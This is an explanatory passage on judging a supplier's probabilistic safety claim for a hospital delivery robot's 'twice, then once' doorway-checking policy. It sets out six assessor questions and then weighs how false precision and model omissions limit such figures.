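Suppose a supplier claims to have verified that the robot's "twice, then once" policy has a conflict probability of 0.0040 per delivery, within the hospital's cap of 0.005. There is no point in testing how sensitive the 0.0040 figure is until we know that the controller can be built.

1. What could the robot and its testers observe? The controller in the model should act only on sensor readings. A perfect record with an imperfect sensor suggests that it had access to the true state. Another bad sign is a test log that comes from the robot's own camera, because a conflict with a person the camera missed will not appear in it.

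2. Which policy does the figure assume? "The tool calculated it" is a bad answer, since the tool may have returned a maximum, a minimum or the result for one fixed rule. The assessor should also check that all the figures belong to the same policy. A brochure could combine the 0.967 probability of safe arrival from looking once each time with the 0.0005 conflict probability from "twice, then stop", although no single policy achieves both.

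3. Where did the probabilities come from? A good answer gives counts, dates and conditions, such as 5 misses in 100 trials by day on a named ward. Round numbers without counts are a bad sign. So are trials on the same images that the engineers used to tune the detector.

4. How does the result move when the probabilities change? The supplier should know where the claim breaks. Changing one input at a time, the conflict probability reaches 0.005 when the miss rate rises from 0.05 to 0.061, when the chance that somebody is in the doorway rises from 0.2 to 0.23, or when the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1 to 0.17. False alarms matter because they send more deliveries on to the riskier single look. The interval from 100 trials allows a miss rate of up to 0.113, so the claim is not yet established. A supplier who has varied the inputs only within a range where the claim holds has given a bad answer.

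5. What lies outside the model? "Nothing" is the worst answer, but a long list of exclusions with no consequences is little better. For each exclusion, the supplier should explain how the robot or the staff will notice it and what happens next. The EU regulation requires something similar on the road, where a vehicle must recognise when it reaches the limits of its operating conditions and then come to a safe stop.

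6. What happens on an undecided verdict? Suppose a trial of 1,000 deliveries has 3 conflicts, and the ceiling camera failed during another 20. Leaving those 20 out gives a conflict rate of 0.003, but if all of them were conflicts the rate would be 0.023. A supplier who silently drops undecided runs, or counts them as successes, may be hiding the very deliveries that went wrong. The robot also needs a rule for an undecided reading during a run, and "carry on" is rarely a good one at a doorway.

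A supplier can answer all six questions well without settling whether the robot should be allowed on the ward. Fisher and colleagues describe certification as a legal rather than scientific assessment, usually with an external review.

### False precision

A sceptic can accept every calculation so far and still reject the results. Suppose a supplier calculates a rate of 10⁻⁷ serious accidents per hour, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, in which case the true rate is 10⁻⁴. That possibility contributes 10⁻⁶ to the expected rate, ten times the calculated figure. If the supplier improves the brakes until the calculated rate is 10⁻⁸, the expected total falls only from about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. Nearly all the risk comes from what the model may omit, and the 1% is itself a guess. The sceptic would conclude that the figure of 10⁻⁷ is worse than no figure, because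 it looks like a measurement and discourages people from asking about possible omissions.

A precise figure can also depend on an unchecked assumption. "Twice, then once" has a conflict probability of 0.0055 if somebody is in the doorway a quarter of the time, which fails the hospital's cap, but 0.0040 if somebody is there a fifth of the time, which passes. If nobody has counted how often the doorway is occupied, a supplier can choose the assumption that passes and report the result to two significant digits.

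The usual reply is that many decisions need only a comparison, which can be correct even when the absolute figures are badly wrong. "Twice, then once" has a conflict probability of 0.0040, against 0.0134 for looking once each time. If the miss rate is really 0.1, the figures become 0.0090 and 0.0266, and the first policy is still much safer. If the second reading always repeats the first one's error, the first policy's conflict probability more than triples to 0.0127 but remains slightly below 0.0134. An omitted hazard that adds the same amount to both probabilities, such as a fire door that might swing shut on any delivery, leaves the difference unchanged. Similarly, an engineer can learn from sensitivity results that occupancy matters more than false alarms without relying on any figure to three decimal places.

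The reply fails when the omission affects one option more than the other. A robot that looks twice stands in the corridor about one time unit longer per delivery on average. The model leaves out any risk from standing there, but somebody might trip over the robot or squeeze past it into a trolley. If each extra unit causes an equally serious incident with probability above 0.0093, looking once each time is safer. A sensitivity analysis of the original model would not reveal this, because it varies only the inputs that the model has.

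It also fails when the decision depends on an absolute level, such as whether to put the robot on the ward at all. It usually fails in comparisons with human drivers or porters too, because the human figure comes from accident records and the machine's from a model. The records include kinds of accident that the model leaves out, so the errors do not cancel, and they tend to favour the machine.

The strength of the sceptic's charge depends on how soon experience can correct the figure. In its first two months, the robot makes 1,200 deliveries, and the model predicts about five conflicts. If the ceiling camera records twelve, the hospital has good reason to reject the model, because if the model were right, twelve or more would occur by chance only about once in 250 such trials. But at one injury per thousand conflicts, the model predicts one injury in about 34 years, and the hospital will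 have replaced the robot long before it could test that prediction.
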